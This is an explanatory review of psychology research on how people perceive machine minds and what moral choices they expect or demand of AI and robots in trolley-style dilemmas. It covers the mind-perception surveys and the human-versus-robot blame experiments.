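# How Beliefs About Machine Minds Shape the Values People Expect AI to Have

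## What people mean when they attribute values to a machine

Most people have some idea of how an artificial intelligence (AI) would behave in a moral conflict, even if they know little about how it works. Psychologists study these ideas by describing a hard choice, telling some participants that a person faces it and others that a machine does, and comparing the answers. The research draws on older work on how people perceive minds and on moral psychology, the study of how people judge right and wrong.

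In one recurring story, a train has lost its brakes and is heading for five workers who cannot get off the track. A computer controls the switch ahead. If it leaves the switch alone, the five die, and if it moves the switch, the train turns onto a siding and kills one worker there. What will the computer do?

People attribute a value to a machine when they expect it to put one consideration ahead of another when it cannot satisfy both. Suppose a computer must decide whether to turn a train away from five people and toward one. Someone who says it will turn the train, because it will simply compare five deaths with one, has attributed a value to the computer, even if they don't believe it cares about anyone on the tracks.

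Psychologists call a story of this kind a sacrificial dilemma, because harming one person would save several others. Turning the train is the utilitarian choice, meaning the one with the best total outcome. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, describe utilitarianism as a theory on which only consequences matter. Deontological theories also count rights, duties and obligations, so a killing can be wrong even if it does more good than harm. Leaving the switch alone out of respect for the rule against killing is the deontological choice. These labels describe the options, and people can choose either one without holding the matching theory. A signaller might turn the train in a panic, or leave the switch alone for fear of prosecution.

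### The switch and the footbridge

The story comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), she imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. She compared the driver to a judge faced with rioters who will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a crime. The judge can save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person would die instead of five, yet most people would let the driver steer and would be appalled at the judge.

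The doctrine of double effect, which Foot was examining, offers an explanation. It holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm one foresees but does not aim at, where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means. In Foot's illustration, the man on the narrow track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives. The driver does not climb down and kill him with a crowbar, because the plan never required his death. The judge's plan does require a death, so if the victim proves hard to hang, the judge must find another way to kill him.

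*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) supplied the two cases that psychologists now use most. In the switch case, a bystander with no responsibility for the train can turn it away from five people and toward one. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands above the track next to a very heavy man, whose body would stop the train if someone pushed him off. Thomson thought that the bystander may turn the train, and reported that everybody she asked about the footbridge said that pushing the man would be wrong. In the switch case, the one person's death is a side effect of turning the train, so the five would still live if that person vanished just before the bystander acted. In the footbridge case, the man's death is the means of saving the five, who would die if he vanished because there would be no body to stop the train.

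Philosophers disagree about whether this difference explains the verdicts. Foot came to prefer the explanation that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help. The tram driver must injure somebody either way, while the judge would injure one man in order to help five others. Thomson objected to the means test with a variant in which the siding loops back to the main track, so that the one person's body is needed to stop the train. Turning the train still seemed permissible to her. Her own explanation was that shoving a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt, while turning a train onto a siding violates nobody's rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Thomson later changed her mind and argued that the bystander would also be wrong to turn the train.

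In both the switch and footbridge cases, one person's death saves five, but the person dies in a different way. Psychologists can therefore learn more from using the two cases together than from the switch case alone. If people expect a computer to turn the train, they may think that it only counts lives, or equally that it follows the rules most humans follow, since many humans find turning the train acceptable. Expecting a robot to push the man off the footbridge is much harder to reconcile with ordinary rules. Myers and Everett make a similar point about advisers, whose different answers to the two cases can be especially revealing of their values.

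### Folk theories and perceived minds

Hardly anyone who answers the question about the computer has seen its code. They rely on a folk theory, a set of everyday, mostly untaught beliefs that people use to explain and predict something. People have folk theories of weather, illness and thrown balls, and an especially rich one of other people's minds. An onlooker who sees a woman run toward a bus stop assumes that she wants to catch the bus and believes it is about to leave. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* describes such inferences as quick and very helpful for predicting and understanding what others do. A folk theory can be useful and still be wrong about how the thing works, and the risk is greater when people apply a theory they formed about humans to a machine.

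Mind perception is the judgment that another being has certain mental capacities, whether or not it has them. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) divided these capacities into two groups, agency and experience, and most later work on machines uses their terms. Agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan, control oneself and act. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel, for example pain, fear or pleasure. It does not refer to practice or expertise, so a surgical robot that has performed ten thousand operations may have no experience in this sense.

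Something can seem more capable of planning and acting than of feeling, or the reverse. Theriault and Young (2014), who connect these two capacities to folk psychology, give the examples of a robot that seems able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear, and a baby who plainly has sensations but can barely form an intention and act on it. "How much of a mind does it have?" is therefore a poor question to ask about a machine, because people may attribute a good deal of one capacity to it and very little of the other.

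### Four questions about the same machine

People can also mean several things when they say what they "expect" of the computer at the switch. They may be predicting what it will do or prescribing what it should do. After the event, they may be evaluating how wrong the act was or how much blame someone deserves for it. Or they may be deciding whether they trust the machine enough to rely on it.

Suppose a commuter reads about the computer in the newspaper. She predicts that it will turn the train, because she thinks it will count lives. She thinks it should leave the switch alone, because she believes no machine should choose who dies. When she learns that it did turn the train and killed the worker on the siding, she calls the act wrong but puts most of the blame on the railway company that installed the system. She would still rather have the computer at the switch than an exhausted signaller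 at the end of a night shift. These views are consistent, but someone who knew only her prediction would be wrong about what she thinks the computer should do, and someone who knew only that she called the act wrong would probably guess wrong about whether she trusts the computer.

The word "expect" can express a prediction, as in "I expect rain", or a demand, as in "I expect you home by ten". With human conduct the two often go together. Voiklis and Malle describe a norm as an instruction that enough people in a community follow and that enough of them expect and demand of one another. There is no such settled practice for computers at railway switches, so predictions about what they will do are less closely tied to demands about what they should do. Descriptions of the research can also blur the two. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) summarises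 an earlier train experiment by what people "expected" robots to do, although the participants had given judgments of permissibility, wrongness and blame.

Prescriptions also vary in strength. Everyone Thomson asked about the driver of a runaway trolley agreed that the driver *may* turn it, but only some thought the driver *must*. Likewise, someone who permits the computer to turn the train has not required it to. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the wider literature, Malle (2021) classes such verdicts as norm judgments, which people typically make about actions nobody has yet performed. Malle distinguishes these from answers to "would you do it?", which call for an imagined decision and produce different patterns of response.

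Wrongness and blame also differ. On Malle's account, a judgment of wrongness typically concerns an intentional act that breaks a moral norm. Blame falls on an agent and depends on what the agent caused, whether it acted intentionally, its reasons, and whether it could and should have prevented the outcome. If a faulty sensor made the computer turn the train toward the siding when the main track was empty, nobody did anything wrong on purpose, but people could well blame the engineers who skipped the inspection. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, likewise argue that judgments of wrongness, blame and character give different weight to what was in the agent's mind. This matters a great deal for machines because people are unsure what is in a machine's mind.

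Some researchers study what people think a machine should do separately from how people judge the decisions it makes. Chu and Liu (2023), in *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas*, asked the first question in one study and the second in another, about both humans and robots in the switch and footbridge cases.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust a machine less than a human who performs equally well or gives the same advice. A person can show this aversion while agreeing with everything the machine recommends, so Myers and Everett try to separate trust in an adviser from agreement with the advice. For example, the commuter's neighbour would have turned the train himself, but he may still not want a computer that does so without hesitation.

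### A hypothesis with three links

Much of the research bears on the hypothesis that people see AI as more able to think than to feel, and that they expect it to make calculating choices, such as turning the train in the trolley problem, because they think it does not feel. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the view that emotion is what usually stops people from pushing a man off a footbridge to save others. If so, an agent without emotion would decide only by counting the lives saved and lost.

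Each link needs its own evidence. To test the claim about perception, researchers have to collect ratings of both capacities, since people who give machines a low rating for feeling may think machines have no mind of any kind. To test the claim about expected choices, they need predictions of what a machine would do and what a human would do in the same position. If nine in ten people think the computer will turn the train, and nine in ten think a human signaller would too, the result doesn't show that people expect anything different from machines. Researchers cannot replace these predictions with judgments about what a machine should do or whether it deserves blame. The commuter, for example, was sure the computer would turn the train even though she thought it should leave the switch alone.

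The causal claim is the hardest to establish, because the other two could both be true without it. People might expect the computer to turn the train because they assume its engineers told it to minimise deaths, because they associate computers with arithmetic, or because they have seen many films about cold robots. None of these reasons requires a belief about what the machine can feel. Even if beliefs about the machine's mind do matter, the expectation might come mostly from its supposed skill at planning and little from its supposed lack of feeling.

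### Measuring a belief and changing it

Researchers have two main ways to test the causal claim. The cheaper one is to measure the belief and run a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one variable's effect on another is consistent with passing through a third. Zhang, Chen and Xu (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and moral dilemmas*, took the measuring approach when they asked people what AI would choose and also recorded how warm and how competent it seemed. (Warmth is the impression that someone means well, and competence the impression that they are able to do what they intend.)

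In an invented example, half the participants read about a human signaller and half about the computer. On average, the computer group rates its agent 10 points likelier to turn the train, on a scale from 0 to 100, and 3 points less able to feel, on a seven-point scale. Among participants who read about the same agent, each one-point drop in perceived feeling is associated with a likelihood rating 2 points higher. Multiplying 3 by 2 gives 6, so 6 of the 10 points are consistent with a path through perceived feeling, and the other 4 reflect everything else. In the usual notation, the total effect *c* (10) equals the direct effect *c′* (4) plus the product *ab* (6), where *a* is the agent's effect on the belief and *b* is the belief's association with the prediction among people who judged the same agent.

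The weak point is *b*, because participants were randomly assigned an agent to read about but not their beliefs about its feelings. Some may have decided first that the computer would turn the train and then rated it as unfeeling to match. Others may have assumed that it follows its programming, which would both lower their rating of its feelings and make them more likely to predict that it would turn the train. Either process could produce the same 6 points. Malle raises a related difficulty in research on blame, where mediation results sometimes fit a disputed model without showing that the model is correct.

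The stronger method is to change the belief by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of the same machine, some of which describe it as having feelings. If people's predictions then differ, the descriptions caused the difference. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo did something similar by changing a few words to create four descriptions of a machine called Alice, with high or low agency and high or low experience. But their participants rated how wrong Alice's actions were, so the experiment tests what affects people's evaluations. A test of the three-link hypothesis would need participants to make predictions.

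It is also difficult to change one belief about a machine without changing others. Malle warns that information about a person's character routinely leads people to infer other things, such as mental states or obligations, and a description of a machine can do the same. Readers who learn that the computer feels fear may also start to think of it as cleverer, or more like a human in general. The usual check is to have participants rate the machine's mental capacities, as Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo did with Alice before participants judged any of the actions. If a sentence about fear also raises the ratings for planning, a change in people's judgments could come from either belief.

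## The 2007 survey of perceived minds and its successors

The idea that people see machines as better at thinking than at feeling comes largely from a one-page paper published in *Science* in 2007. Gray and colleagues noted that researchers had generally assumed people perceive minds on a single scale, with a dog, for example, above a frog and below a person. They tested this assumption with an online questionnaire, the Mind Survey, and analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

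### Thirteen characters and eighteen capacities

Visitors to the site saw photographs and short descriptions of 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Gray and colleagues described Kismet as a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals by sight and sound and responds with its gaze, facial expressions, posture and babbling.

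Each survey covered a single question. Eighteen concerned a mental capacity, such as feeling pain, remembering things or telling right from wrong, and six called for a personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. Someone who picked the survey on pain compared all 78 possible pairs of characters, rating on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of feeling it. Each question received about 100 completed surveys.

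Averaging the answers produced a table of scores for 13 characters on 18 capacities. Gray and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that can reproduce most of the pattern in a large table. If the characters that score high on hunger also score high on fear, the two columns carry much the same information and one dimension can represent both. Two dimensions, experience and agency, reproduced nearly the whole table. Hunger, fear, pain and pleasure were most closely tied to experience, and self-control, morality and memory to agency.

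The strength of such a tie is called a loading. A loading near 1 means that a capacity follows the dimension almost perfectly. Hunger loaded 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control showed almost the reverse pattern. Consciousness loaded 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, while thought loaded 0.68 and 0.73, so thought counts as agency by a margin of 0.05. Telling right from wrong was one of the clearest marks of agency, with a loading of 0.93. People therefore credit a character that scores high on agency with self-restraint and a conscience, not just an ability to calculate.

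### Where the robot fell

Kismet scored moderate in agency and low in experience. The original paper shows the robot's position only in a chart. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) places it between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl on agency, and at about the level of the dead woman on experience. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) also summarises the result as moderate agency and low experience. The robot was "high in agency" only relative to its own experience score, and adult humans scored far above it on both dimensions. God was the character that best fitted the description of a powerful mind with few feelings.

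Kismet's "moderate" score shows only where it stood among the 13 characters, because respondents compared them with one another. Several of the others (the fetus, the dead woman, the unconscious man) can do very little, so Kismet would have looked less capable among healthy adults. It was also built to seem sociable, and a welding arm or a chess program might have scored differently.

The respondents found the survey through links on psychology websites. They were 30 years old on average, and 64% were women. Gray and colleagues also compared how different groups rated the characters and found, for example, that Republicans rated the robot lower in agency than Democrats did. But 23 of the 234 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 12, so any single difference is weak evidence.

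### Punishment and harm

The paper's moral argument rests on two of the personal judgments. One survey asked which of two characters would be more deserving of punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the 13 characters, the answers had a correlation of 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Another survey asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers had a correlation of 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues related this pattern to Aristotle's distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them. They linked perceived agency to responsibility and perceived experience to rights, such as the right not to be harmed.

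If that is correct, people should hold a robot like Kismet somewhat responsible for what it does, while feeling that they owe it very little. The evidence for the general rule is weaker than its later influence suggests. Each correlation is based on 13 averages, so one unusual character, such as God, can shift it considerably. The harm question also measured respondents' own reluctance to hurt a character, which does not show that they believed it had a right not to be hurt. Later experiments support the idea that the two perceptions have different effects. Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, found that people gave more money to robots described as able to feel, and entrusted more to robots described as able to plan.

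The 2007 survey included no questions about what the characters would do in a trolley dilemma, so it is relevant only to the first step of the hypothesis, the claim about perception.

### Body, heart and mind

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, repeated the survey with 248 new participants and found the same two dimensions, but doubted that these dimensions show how people divide up the mind. Each respondent in 2007 had compared many characters on one capacity, and so never had to consider whether joy belongs with pain or with pride. Weisman and colleagues instead had each participant rate one character on 40 capacities. They began with a beetle and a robot because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do, and the researchers could use those disagreements to see which capacities people group together. A later study covered 21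 entities, from a stapler to an adult human.

In all four studies, the capacities fell into three groups. The body group contained hunger, pain, tiredness and fear. The heart group contained embarrassment, pride and guilt, along with telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint. The mind group contained remembering, seeing, detecting sounds, making choices and working toward a goal. Each group mixed elements of experience and agency, so neither formed a group of its own.

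This would change the description of a robot from "it thinks but does not feel" to "it has a mind, but little body or heart". Participants readily agreed that a robot can see things and sense temperatures, which are broadly forms of experience, but largely denied that it has free will or can tell right from wrong, which sound like forms of agency.

Grouping guilt with the ability to tell right from wrong has a bigger consequence for the causal claim. A person who thinks a robot has no heart may think both that it would feel no horror at pushing the man off the footbridge and that it doesn't understand that pushing people off bridges is wrong. Either belief could explain why she expects it to push him. The three-link hypothesis needs the explanation about horror, but measuring only a general lack of "heart" cannot show which belief is responsible.

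In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) also found three dimensions but grouped the capacities differently. He argued that the 2007 survey's 18 capacities were too few and too uneven, omitting perception and representing some kinds of capacity with a single item. He had 148 students rate one agent each on 28 capacities, then had 415 online participants rate an adult, a toddler, a cat or a home care robot on 54. His affect dimension includes hunger, pain, anger and joy. Moral and mental regulation includes having values and obligations, as well as deliberating, planning and choosing. Reality interaction includes perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating.

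This division separates feeling from conscience, so a researcher could measure beliefs about both and see which predicts what people expect an AI to do in the footbridge dilemma. It also separates different kinds of thinking. Someone may believe that the computer at the switch knows exactly where every train is but cannot deliberate about what matters. If he expects it only to count lives, that belief could be the reason, whatever he believes about its feelings.

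Malle also asked some participants which capacities they would *like* a home robot or a military robot to have. Their answers split the capacities further, into five groups. Pleasant and sociable feelings such as gratitude were separate from anger, stress and pain, and moral understanding was separate from social understanding. People apparently make finer distinctions about what they want from a robot than about what it is like, which is another reason to keep wishes apart from predictions.

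### The case for a single dimension

Other psychologists have argued that people perceive minds on a single scale, from no mind to a highly developed one. They had each student rate about 40 entities, from inanimate objects to adult humans, on every mental capacity listed. One dimension accounted for roughly 80 to 85% of the variation in ratings. However, the lists contained only six to nine capacities, which left little chance of finding further groups of capacities.

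The 2007 results lend this view some support. Factor analysis first finds the axis that captures as much of the variation as possible, and researchers then usually rotate the axes so that each capacity lies close to one of them. Gray and colleagues report that experience accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for 8%, but those percentages belong to the axes before rotation. The loadings in their supplement give the two rotated dimensions about 48% each. The 88% is therefore better read as the share of a general "amount of mind" than as a sign that feeling matters eleven times as much as thinking. Most of the differences between a frog, a girl and a grown man lie along that general axis.

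A single dimension would do little to weaken the three-link hypothesis's claim about perception, because machines can depart from a pattern that holds for most beings. Pupils who are good at mathematics tend to be good at reading, so one dimension of school ability may describe a class quite well, yet a particular pupil can still score 59 in one subject and 12 in the other. A single dimension would weaken the causal claim more. If ratings of thinking and feeling nearly always rise and fall together, it is hard to tell statistically which of them accounts for a prediction, and even harder to change one belief without the other.

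The number of dimensions a study finds seems to depend heavily on the task and the list of capacities, and there may be no single right number. Weisman and colleagues suggest that people could use one framework to compare beings and another to think about the parts of a mind. The hypothesis depends more on whether people rate machines lower for feeling than for thinking. Newer surveys have asked about machines far more familiar than Kismet.

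### Fourteen machines and a chicken

Ladak and colleagues surveyed 975 US residents, matched to the national population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant rated 13 entities, drawn at random from a list of 26, after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each. Fourteen of the 26 were AI systems, including ChatGPT, the voice assistant Alexa, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, Tesla's Full Self-Driving car, a robot puppy called Jennie, and Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. The others included a rock, a plate, a chicken, a corporation and an adult human.

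Participants answered two questions about each capacity on a scale from 0 to 100. The agency questions were about self-control and about making plans and working toward goals. The experience questions were about pain and pleasure. Ladak and colleagues also measured what they call moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. They measured moral patiency by asking how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

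| Average rating (0–100) | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 22 | Cicero, 39 | 94 |
| Experience | Roomba, 5 | Jennie, 17 | 97 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23 | Full Self-Driving car, 55 | 94 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18 | Jennie, 36 | 95 |

The machines were rated higher on agency than on experience, but low on both. Cicero, the top-rated machine for agency, scored about the same as a chicken. On experience, ChatGPT was statistically indistinguishable from a rock, and even Jennie scored far below an ant. Ladak and colleagues describe the machines as low to moderate in agency. Kismet's seemingly higher position in the 2007 survey, between a chimpanzee and a child, does not show that opinion of machines has fallen since, because the two studies used different scales and compared the machines with different entities. Of the other entities, the corporation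 had the most similar profile, with more agency than experience, although it scored higher than the machines on both.

Machines rated higher in agency were not always rated more morally responsible. Cicero had the highest rating for agency but ranked above only two other machines in moral agency, where the Full Self-Driving car ranked first among the machines, level with a chimpanzee. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may have been thinking about the harm each machine could do, since a car, unlike a board-game program, can kill someone. They also mention that people are generally averse to machines making moral decisions, and so may scrutinise such machines more closely.

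The most surprising result is that perceived experience, the capacity to feel, predicted moral agency more strongly for machines than for other entities. In the 2007 survey, experience had little to do with deserving punishment. Among the 14 machines in the new study, participants who rated a machine 10 points higher for experience tended to rate it about 2.6 points higher for moral agency, when its agency rating was the same. The corresponding figure for agency was 2.8. In a further analysis of all 26 entities, experience had practically no link to moral agency for the humans, animals and objects, but a positive one for the machines. Even for the machines, that analysis found moral agency more than three times as strongly linked to agency as to experience.

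Ladak and colleagues had not planned the comparison between AIs and other entities in advance, and they call for a new test. The result is also correlational, and agency and experience together explained only 11% of the variation in the machines' moral agency ratings. If the result holds up, the 2007 division, which linked agency to responsibility and experience to rights, does not fully apply to machines. Perhaps people find it hard to hold something responsible when it can feel neither guilt nor punishment. This explanation fits the hypothesis that feeling matters to how people think about a machine's moral conduct, although the participants evaluated machines and made no predictions about them.

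### Consciousness attributed to ChatGPT

People rate ChatGPT as much more capable when the questions cover intelligence more broadly. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults in July and August 2024 to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental states. (A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text.) The ten states related to intelligence, such as memory, knowing, reasoning and planning, averaged 59. The ten related to experience, such as fear, guilt, hope and pleasure, averaged 12.

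In the study by Ladak and colleagues, no machine reached 40 for agency. The two studies used different samples, but they also asked different questions, and people have more reason to credit a chatbot with knowledge, which is what they use it for, than with self-control. Malle's distinction between knowing things and regulating oneself would predict such a difference. Both studies found low ratings for feeling.

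Colombatto and colleagues also asked whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences. About 43% of participants chose the lowest point on the scale, "clearly does not", and the other 57% allowed at least some possibility. The median answer was 6 out of 100. When two of the same researchers put the question to 300 US residents 13 months earlier, only 33% ruled consciousness out. Live Science's headline about that earlier survey, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, could easily mislead, because an answer above the bottom of the scale is not necessarily a belief. When a nationally representative US survey that Ladak and colleagues cite asked a yes-or-no question, only 10% of people believed that ChatGPT was sentient.

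On these figures, outright denial became more common between 2023 and 2024. The comparison is imperfect because the later participants also took a quiz on countries' populations, with often wrong advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. But those who took the quiz before rating ChatGPT attributed slightly more consciousness to it than those who rated it first, so the quiz does not obviously explain the change. The figures at least show no sign that the public is rapidly coming to believe that chatbots feel.

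### Is AI coming to seem warmer?

People can see something as warm, meaning that it has good intentions, without thinking that it feels. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like...", and collected 11,790 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024. People compared AI to calculators, brains, search engines, genies, children and thieves. Over the period, comparisons to friends, teachers and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became rarer. By the researchers' measures, the warmth expressed in the metaphors rose by 41% and the share that made AI sound human rose by 34%, while the competence expressed fell by 8%.

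Cheng and colleagues calculated warmth from participants' metaphors rather than asking them to rate it. They used a language model to turn each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured whether it lay closer to words such as "friendly" or to their opposites. The method misjudges some answers, scoring "It grinds my gears" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Such errors may largely cancel out over thousands of answers, and the growing number of metaphors comparing AI to a friend or teacher is consistent with the scores. The 41% is a relative increase in an average score on a scale from −1 to 1, so it doesn't mean that 41% more people came to see AI as kind.

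So AI did come to seem warmer to Americans, at least in the metaphors they chose up to August 2024. Those answers are now more than two years old and concern much weaker chatbots. They also don't show that people had started to believe machines have feelings. One participant compared AI to a genius friend without much emotional capacity. Another compared it to a god that can draw on more data than humans to make logical decisions, but lacks "the empathy and morality that keep decisions fair for most". The second comparison is very close to the three-link hypothesis, though it is one answer among almost 12,000.

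If beliefs about an AI's warmth and beliefs about its capacity to feel are changing separately, it matters which of them shapes the choices people expect it to make. Someone who now thinks of a chatbot as a kind teacher might stop expecting it to push one man off a footbridge to save five, even if she is as sure as ever that it feels nothing. Or she might still expect it to decide by counting lives, but to explain the decision politely.

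How much a chatbot seems to feel may also depend more on how it talks than on how clever it is. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) cites a survey in which expressing emotion and reflecting on its own thinking made a chatbot seem conscious more than appearing knowledgeable did, though the same cue persuaded some respondents and put others off. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026), which reviews similar findings, gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a phrase that makes a system seem more conscious. Researchers could test the hypothesis that a perceived lack of feeling makes people expect calculating choices by comparing two equally capable chatbots, only one of which talks about its doubts and feelings. If the hypothesis is right, people who find that chatbot's talk convincing should expect fewer such choices from it than from the other.

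## The repair robot in the mine

People who think that a machine can plan but not feel might still hold it to the same moral rules as a person. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare how people judge a human and a robot in the same moral dilemma. Its experiments tested something narrower than whether people expect robots to be utilitarian, though other researchers often cite it as evidence that they do. Only part of the result has held up since.

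### Two experiments in a coal mine

A repairman is inspecting the rail system in a coal mine when he sees four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train continues, it will hit a wall and kill all four. He can switch it onto a side rail, where it would slow down and they would live. But the train would then kill a miner working on the side rail, who is wearing a headset to protect him from the noise of a power tool. Some participants read this version, and others read about "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in the same position.

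In the first experiment, with 157 participants, 65% said the repairman was permitted to divert the train, and 78% said the robot was. The p-value was .08, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Psychologists usually want that figure to be below 5%. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalysed data from 127 of the original participants and found a smaller gap, 65% against 74%, with a p-value of .36.

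The results of the second experiment, with 159 participants, were much more striking. 49% called it morally wrong for the repairman to divert the train, but only 13% called it wrong for the robot. For leaving the train alone, the figures were 15% for the repairman and 30% for the robot. Blame followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the repairman an average of 60 for diverting the train and 12 for doing nothing. The robot's averages were 40 and 29.

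Participants also judged the second agent after the first, and their answers depended on the order. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, found the same effect with 199 new participants and a slightly different story. Of those who judged the repairman first, 14% thought he was wrong to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that did nothing. The repairman's behaviour was the same in both cases, so the comparison must have changed the standard people applied. Scheutz and Malle speculate that after people have considered a robot, letting fate take its course starts to look like passive machine behaviour.

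Malle and colleagues report that people "more strongly expected" the robot to sacrifice one person for four, where "expected" means demanded. Participants did not predict what the robot would do or rate how well it could think or feel, so the results concern the norms people apply to robots. General leniency toward machines does not explain the whole pattern, because participants judged the robot more harshly than the repairman for doing nothing.

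### Drawings of the robot

Readers have to imagine what a "state-of-the-art repair robot" looks like, so *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) added drawings. Each of its 633 participants saw a man, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot, or a stationary "AI" that watched the mine through cameras. The text about the two robots was identical.

Participants blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, and the mechanical robot more for doing nothing. They judged the humanoid robot and the AI much as they judged the man. Malle and Scheutz suggest that the mechanical drawing may have made people think of a rational, "utilitarian" agent little affected by guilt. This explanation is close to the three-link hypothesis, but they did not test it. In a later experiment they asked what robots in general can do, and participants rated robots very low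 for experience and moderate for agency, whichever picture they had seen. The ratings gave no sign that the drawings worked by changing how much the robot seemed to feel, but a question about robots in general could easily miss a belief about one particular robot.

The evidence that appearance matters is also weaker than it first seems. The pattern of blame for the mechanical robot differed reliably from the pattern for the man, and the pattern for the humanoid robot did not, but the difference between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = .11). A second experiment, with 941 participants, did not replicate the result, because people blamed every agent more for acting, including the mechanical robot. In a third, with 423 participants, acting meant opening a chute to drop a heavy cart onto the track and slow the train. Participants again blamed the man much more for acting and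 the mechanical robot slightly more for doing nothing (p = .08). Among those who saw no picture, the corresponding p-value was .031, but that fits only a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about .06.

Small changes in wording also mattered. In the first experiment, the difference between man and mechanical robot disappeared when the text described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of switching it onto the side rail. The original paper's most quotable result has held up worst. In 2015, 49% condemned the repairman for diverting the train and 13% condemned the robot, but none of the three experiments reproduced this large gap in wrongness. Malle and Scheutz write that by then they usually saw only a weak gap or none in their laboratory.

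Participants also rated agents who diverted the train as more trustworthy and intelligent than agents who did nothing. This was true even of the man, although they blamed him more for diverting it than for doing nothing.

Many participants refused to judge a machine. In the first experiment with drawings, about 17% rejected artificial agents as targets of wrongness judgments and 36% as targets of blame, often because they held the programmers responsible. These participants tend to set the blame scale to zero, which can be mistaken for forgiveness, so the researchers repeat their analyses without them. That makes the remaining answers easier to interpret, but it removes people only from the machine groups, which may leave those groups with a larger share of participants who take robots seriously as moral agents. In the 2016 experiments, the main results were much the same with or without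 the excluded participants.

### Reluctant robots in Japan and the United States

Komatsu and colleagues separated two judgments that the original paper had conflated: what people permit before the agent decides, and how much they blame it afterwards. They expected norms to vary more between countries than blame, because norms depend on culture, whereas people everywhere assign blame by considering causes, intentions and reasons. They gave the original switch story to 503 people in Japan, then gave the chute story to people in both countries and analysed answers from 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans.

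Japanese participants were more willing to permit a robot than a human to carry out the sacrifice (65% to 55% in the switch story, 51% to 40% in the chute story). Americans made no such distinction in the chute story (55% for the robot, 57% for the human). Komatsu and colleagues add that people in later American replications of the 2015 study also applied the same norm to both agents. So little evidence remains that Americans hold robots to a special utilitarian norm, even though the original study was American.

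The difference in blame proved more durable, but its shape has changed, as these average ratings show.

| Blame (0–100) | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, switch | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Malle and Scheutz, switch, mechanical robot | 48 | 28 | 24 | 31 |
| Malle and Scheutz, chute, mechanical robot | 50 | 32 | 34 | 39 |
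| Komatsu and colleagues, switch, Japan | 38 | 22 | 36 | 30 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, chute, both countries | 41 | 14 | 42 | 24 |

In three of the five rows, people blamed even the robot more for killing one person than for letting four die. That is an odd way to treat an agent from which they demand the utilitarian choice. In the earlier studies, they also blamed the human much more than the robot for acting, but this gap had vanished by 2021. The feature common to all five rows is that a robot that does nothing receives more blame than a human who does nothing. (The table leaves out the failed experiment of 2016, for which Malle and Scheutz give only the differences between acting and doing nothing.)

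Komatsu and colleagues point out that the cause may lie in how people see humans. Most people can understand why a repairman would hesitate to kill someone, so they judge him less harshly. They may not be able to understand a robot's hesitation in the same way, so they don't show it the same leniency. If this is right, a perceived lack of feeling could well matter because it reduces people's sympathy for the robot, even if they don't believe that robots calculate.

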